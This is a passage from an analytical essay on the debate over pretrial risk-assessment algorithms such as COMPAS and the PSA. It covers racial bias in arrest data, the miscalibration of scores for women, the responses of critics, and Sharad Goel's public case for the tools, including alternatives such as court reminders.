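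A calibration check that uses the same arrests cannot detect this. Suppose half the people in each of two groups sell drugs after release, and the police catch 60 percent of the sellers in one group and 30 percent in the other. Then 30 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second will be arrested again. A tool that reports those figures is perfectly calibrated to arrests, but it rates the first group as twice as risky for the same behavior. The finding that COMPAS is calibrated has this weakness because it is based on new arrests for any crime, including nonviolent ones.

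The essay suggests predicting something that courts can measure better. New York City's tool predicted missed court dates, which a court observes directly. Other tools predict violent crime, where arrests appear less biased. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested the suggestion about violent crime with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were black.

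This seems to help the op-ed, since such arrests would understate the risk of black defendants relative to white ones. But Fogliato and colleagues suspect that the police put less effort into minor violence against black victims, or that black communities trust the police less and cooperate less. They also found that the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes they analyzed. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the data exclude unreported crimes. Arrests for violence are probably a better measure than drug arrests, but still an imperfect one. In Broward, 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for violence, so the racial gap persists with this measure.

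Critics add that policing distorts the facts that go into a score. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, in Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate*, objects that pretrial tools are built mostly on police and court records, with no input from the communities those records describe. A past arrest counts against a defendant even if it reflects where the police patrolled. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this can happen but consider it easier to fix. Given an accurate measure of new crime, a model that includes race would learn to give less weight to a black defendant's old drug arrests. Yet most designers leave race out for legal reasons, which rules out this correction. In the earlier paper, adding race to the model of violent arrests did not improve its predictions, which is somewhat reassuring, but overall accuracy can miss a distortion of this kind.

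The other flaw concerns women, who reoffend less often than men with similar records. A tool that scores both sexes the same way therefore overstates women's risk. In Broward, women with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Wisconsin uses sex-specific scores, and its supreme court approved them because they are more accurate.

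In this case it is fair to blame the algorithm, or at least the county that chose it, because the scores were wrong about an identifiable group and a better version was for sale. Some judges reportedly correct for the error informally. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes something similar in early data from the Dane County trial, where the PSA may have made the judge more lenient toward women regardless of their risk.

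### Whether a true pattern justifies jail

Even a score with none of these flaws would leave black defendants who commit no new crime more likely to be jailed than white defendants who commit none. Chouldechova applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the Broward scores and found that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants would generally receive longer sentences. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased for the person passing sentence, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) objects that the whole debate is too narrow because it judges in isolation a single decision that is part of a structurally discriminatory system.

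Corbett-Davies and Goel partly agree, because they think even a correct forecast does not determine what a court should do. Besides using alternatives to jail, a court could raise the threshold for everybody, so that fewer harmless people from every group are jailed. This is a better reply to the critics than the op-ed's remark about blaming the algorithm, because it addresses the harm to the defendant as well as its cause.

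An experiment on how people judge such gaps gives the op-ed slight support. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with some technical training, to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. Participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for two races when separate models for each race were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models' accuracy. When one model was 10 points more accurate, they tended to prefer a system that kept the gap, even over one that raised the lower accuracy to match the higher. That preference is hard to defend on any theory of fairness, and Tong and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the first numbers they saw. The preference was no longer statistically clear when the group with better results had supplied more of the training data. People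 seem less willing to tolerate a gap if they suspect the data behind it, as critics suspect arrest data. A missed tumor is also a different kind of error from a needless jail stay, and the researchers did not ask about false positives.

### Confinement before and after COMPAS

This statistical argument leaves open whether black defendants fare better with a score or without one. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Overall, confinement fell for both black and white people, but it fell more for white people, who tended to have lower scores, so the racial gap widened.

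This result is awkward for the op-ed's argument that algorithms should be compared with the old system. Black defendants were better off than before but further behind white defendants, and which matters more is a question of values. The study concerns sentences rather than bail, and other changes in the county over the same years could have contributed. It is also unclear how the scores reached the judges, since ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias*, as reprinted by Outlook India, reported that Broward did not use risk assessments in sentencing.

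The evidence on bail is also mixed. Kentucky's recommendations helped white defendants more than black defendants with the same scores, but measures of racial fairness did not change significantly in Dane County.

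## The reaction, and Goel's wider public case

Only a few responses to the op-ed itself are on record. The larger argument over risk scores went on in other articles, including several by Goel, who became more cautious about the evidence from actual courts.

### Responses to the op-ed

Grits for Breakfast, the Texas criminal justice blog that quoted the op-ed a week after publication, agreed with it. The blog's author and a podcast co-host, Amanda Marzullo, thought poor defendants should also have a right to a lawyer at the bail hearing. The lawyer could argue for a client whose situation deserved more sympathy than the score suggested. The blog called the combination of risk assessments and lawyers "risk-assessments-plus".

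This amendment is useful because a score leaves out most of what might matter about a defendant. The few judges who beat the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city said they gave more weight to mental health and to what a defendant could afford. A lawyer could point out such facts to every judge. Decisions would be somewhat less consistent, though, because lawyers differ in skill and judges in how readily they listen.

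A month after the op-ed, the defense lawyer's blog Simple Justice attacked risk algorithms and mocked the idea that "even bad algorithms were better than no algorithms". That line resembles the op-ed's title, but the post doesn't mention the op-ed or its authors. It was prompted by Dressel and Farid's finding that online workers predicted about as well as COMPAS, so it can't be counted as a reply to the op-ed. The post complains that age and past convictions turned out to be the best predictors, when judges had relied on them all along, and that the score therefore only gives "algorithmic cover" to an old bias. In Kentucky, though, such cover seems to have helped defendants.

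The same blog, Simple Justice, had made a better argument three months before the op-ed, in *Will Algorithms Be The Death of Bail?* (2017). New Jersey's jail population had fallen 19 percent in the first five months of that year. The post argued that courts had been demanding bail from so many poor defendants for no good reason that almost any rule for releasing them would have worked, such as releasing everyone who would otherwise have faced bail of $2,500 or less. The post did not test this rule, but it identified a comparison missing from the op-ed's discussion of New Jersey. An algorithm can improve on a very bad system and still do no better than a simple rule against demanding small sums.

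Green cited the op-ed in his 2020 paper as an example of two views he disputes. The first is that risk scores will remove judges' biases. Green answers that discretion moves to other people, such as the officials who decide what each score means. In New Jersey, after several defendants released on gun charges were rearrested, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to make the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its own tool to recommend detention in every case.

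The second view is that a difference in base rates clears an algorithm of discrimination. Green imagines a tool that predicts perfectly who will reoffend and therefore passes every common test of fairness. If past discrimination has left more black people in circumstances that lead to crime, the tool will still rate more of them high risk, and a court that jails them will punish them for those circumstances. Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón also blamed social inequality for the racial gap, but they did so to defend the algorithm, while Green argues that this inequality is why even an accurate score can do harm.

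Unaided judges who predicted accurately would produce the same gap, so this objection is no reason to prefer them to an algorithm. Green rejects both options and wants courts to jail fewer people and to respond to risk with support.

### The 2019 exchange

In July 2019 Chelsea Barabas and Karthik Dinakar, who had earlier proposed using data to find out what drives crime, wrote their own op-ed for The New York Times. According to MIT News, they called risk assessments "fundamentally flawed" because the tools make future violence look more predictable and more certain than it is. They feared this would reinforce the misconceptions behind mass incarceration.

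Their strongest argument is that violence is rare. In Washington, DC, courts release 88 percent of defendants before trial, and about 1 percent of those released are arrested for a violent crime, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). Even among people with the PSA's violence flag, more than nine in ten are not arrested for violence while on release, so a judge who takes the flag to mean that violence is likely will nearly always be wrong.

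Two days after the op-ed by Barabas and Dinakar, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019), a psychologist, a law professor and a computer scientist, replied on the legal news site Law360 with *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. They objected that the tools estimate relative risk. Researchers judge the tools by how well they rank people from low to high risk, and a tool can rank well even when the outcome is rare. This is true, but it does not fully answer the criticism, because a judge considering jail needs to know how high the risk is, and the riskiest people in a mostly harmless group may still be mostly harmless. The threshold rule that Goel and his colleagues derived in 2017 also depends on absolute risk.

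Desmarais and colleagues were right that many tools, including the PSA, publish their scoring rules. They also pointed out that the PSA counts past convictions, whereas the critics had complained about arrest records. They conceded that most studies check the tools against new arrests, but treated this as a fault of the studies. That defense is weak because one of the PSA's own scores is for new arrests. They also said there was no evidence that the tools made racial bias worse, but six months later Green cited research from Kentucky in which racial disparities had grown when judges used a risk assessment.

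Desmarais and colleagues' best argument was about what would happen without the tools. At least half a million people were in American jails awaiting trial on any given day, many because they could not pay bail. Without a tool, judges would consult the same criminal records and would also see the defendant's race. Desmarais and colleagues concluded that calling the tools fundamentally flawed implied keeping the system as it was. Like the 2017 op-ed, this leaves out any third option, such as the investment in communities that Barabas and Dinakar wanted. Desmarais and colleagues also supported that investment, and suggested that the real obstacle might be judges' "deep-seated reluctance to release".

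### The Pretrial Justice Institute's case against the tools

The Pretrial Justice Institute, which campaigns for bail reform, adopted a new position against the tools in 2020, citing racial equity and the research on prediction. It objected that they are built from biased police and court data. Its most original argument is that courts traditionally set bail to stop people from fleeing, but a tool counts every missed court date the same way, whether the defendant left the state or couldn't find a babysitter. Only 3 percent of people released on felony charges fail to appear and are still missing a year later. Many other defendants are poor; among people arrested once in the previous year, 36 percent had annual incomes below $10,000.

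This criticism applies to Goel's writing too. In their 2018 essay, Corbett-Davies and Goel referred to defendants who pose a "flight risk" and praised missed court dates as an outcome that courts can observe perfectly. But a court's record of an absence doesn't show whether the defendant fled.

The institute also compared the meaning of "low" and "high" risk across tools. The table gives the share of defendants expected to miss court at the lowest and highest risk levels of four tools. The figures for Colorado and New York City are 100 minus the institute's appearance rates.

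| Tool | Lowest risk level | Highest risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's tool | 5% | 49% |
| New York City's tool | 7–18% | 37–58% |
| PSA, on Kentucky data | 7.5% | 32.1% |
| Federal courts' tool | 0.7% | 4.6% |

Defendants at the federal tool's highest level were less likely to miss court than those at the PSA's lowest level in Kentucky, where about two-thirds of defendants at the PSA's highest level came to court. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" therefore knows very little about how likely a defendant is to miss court. The table does not show which tool predicts best, because the courts handle different defendants and may count absences differently.

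These differences also limit the consistency that the 2017 op-ed credited to algorithms. In California, 18 counties used Virginia's instrument, 17 used Ohio's, four used COMPAS, two used the PSA and four had built their own. A score may even out differences between judges in one courthouse while similar defendants in neighboring counties are still treated differently.

The institute rejected the tools partly because they predict weakly, but it did not show that judges do better without them, so this objection is incomplete by the op-ed's comparative standard. The distinction between fleeing and missing a bus is more damaging, because it affects what a court should do even when the prediction is correct. A defendant who lacks transport needs a ride, yet nearly three-quarters of counties with a tool told the institute that they used it in deciding whether to release or detain.

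### Goel's public case, from 2016 to 2020

In October 2016, more than a year before the op-ed, Goel and three co-authors responded to ProPublica in The Washington Post with *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016). According to the summary in Philosophy Talk's *Racist Algorithms and Fair Sentencing*, they argued that the company that sold COMPAS and its critics could both be right about the numbers because they held different standards of fairness. A university summary reports that Goel and his co-authors also suggested that courts consider ending bail requirements and using electronic monitoring, so that nobody would be jailed unnecessarily.

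In April 2017, Harvard Business Review (2017) published *Creating Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, by Goel and his co-authors on the two-fact bail checklist. In their research paper, Jung and colleagues call the method "select-regress-and-round". The designer selects a few facts that predict the outcome, estimates by regression how much each should count, and rounds the weights to whole numbers. A judge can work through the resulting checklist by hand and a defendant can check it, which removes the secrecy that surrounded COMPAS.

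Goel discussed that article in the Stanford Engineering interview *Exploring the use of algorithms in the criminal justice system*. He said algorithms can estimate risk but "can't set policy". They can't determine how many people a county should detain, whether it should abolish money bail or how much it should spend on pretrial services. He wanted humans to make the final decision because algorithms also can't account for every factor in every case. The op-ed's closing caution about policy was therefore part of his general position.

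In the interview, Goel defined fairness as applying a single risk threshold to everyone. He said that perhaps the biggest misconception was that people should worry more about algorithms' decisions than about human ones. He called bad data a serious problem but said that humans and algorithms can both use only the information that exists. That is true, but a judge who knows the local police can discount an old drug arrest, while a fixed checklist always counts it the same way.

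Goel also told Stanford Engineering that an algorithm could let courts "detain half as many defendants" without more of them missing court. If he meant the checklist study, he overstated it, because that study estimated who would face bail, and some of those people pay it and go home. The 2018 essay correctly describes the effect as fewer bail demands and gives a smaller figure of 30 percent.

Corbett-Davies and Goel were also more careful in the essay about evidence from working courts. The op-ed had presented New Jersey as a success for algorithms. Eleven months later, they cited a news report on the state's reform only to illustrate how hard it is to isolate the effect of the scores, and added that judges may not follow the recommendations. Virginia was now their only example of improvement in practice, and they reported a smaller increase in releases there than in the op-ed. They still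 found "reason to be optimistic", which was generous given how little the Virginia trial shows about risk scores themselves.

Corbett-Davies and Goel still held that unequal error rates do not make an algorithm biased and that statistical predictions usually beat intuition, for which they cited decades of research on professional judgment. But they now said the truth lay "in between" the hope that algorithms eliminate human bias and the fear that they make old disparities worse. They supported tools built with scientific rigor and public oversight, as part of broader reform.

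California then voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced money bail with a system that relied on algorithms to decide who went home before trial. In *Predictions — Whether Algorithmic or Human — May Not Be Fair*, a Boston Globe op-ed published on the eve of the vote, Goel, Nyarko and Sommers (2020) presented the measure as a question about both bail and the place of predictive algorithms in American society. Their title casts doubt on human predictions too, as the 2017 op-ed had done. Voters rejected the measure.

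### Helping people get to court

Some good evidence supports the alternatives in the 2018 essay. In field studies of people summoned for low-level offenses, text reminders cut the share who missed court from 37.9 to 29.9 percent, and a clearer summons form cut it from 47 to 40.8 percent. In *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates*, Stotler (2025) contrasts reminders with cash bail and finds little evidence that bail affects attendance. Federal policy had moved in favor of cash bail in August 2025, when President Trump signed an order threatening to cut funds to places that had eliminated it.

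A risk assessment tool trained on data from defendants who got no reminders will overestimate the risk of defendants who get them. Green calls these forecasts "zombie predictions", a term he takes from other scholars, and warns that they can lead courts to recommend jail for people whose risk has already fallen. A county that adopts reminders therefore needs to re-estimate its risk scores.

Predictions can instead help a court decide whom to assist. After moving to Harvard, Goel co-wrote *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which uses the example of a program that pays for rides to court. In Boston, black residents tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents, so their rides cost more. The researchers simulated a city where 5,000 black and 5,000 white people had court dates, rides cost $5 per mile and the budget was $10,000. They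 assumed that everyone given a ride would appear, and that each person's chance of appearing without one was known.

Spending the money to get the most people to court produced 730 additional appearances, with about 30 percent of the rides going to black residents. Giving black residents half the rides produced 710 additional appearances. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say the right choice between these policies depends on how much a community values the racial balance of the rides.

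This emphasis differs from that of the 2017 work on bail, which derived a single threshold for everyone from a calculation of harms. The newer paper still opposes fixed fairness rules, including equal error rates and a ban on using race. Its main example is diabetes screening, which the researchers consider worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. A model that ignored race underestimated the risk of Asian patients, so nearly 14 percent of them would have missed a screening likely to benefit them. It also overestimated the risk of white patients, so about 9 percent of them would have had a screening that was not worthwhile.

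But in the ride program, the researchers accept that a community may reasonably give up some court appearances for racial balance, 20 out of 730 in their simulation. A mistaken prediction also does much less harm there than in a bail hearing. If the model wrongly predicts that someone will miss court, the county wastes money on a ride, but nobody goes to jail because of the error.
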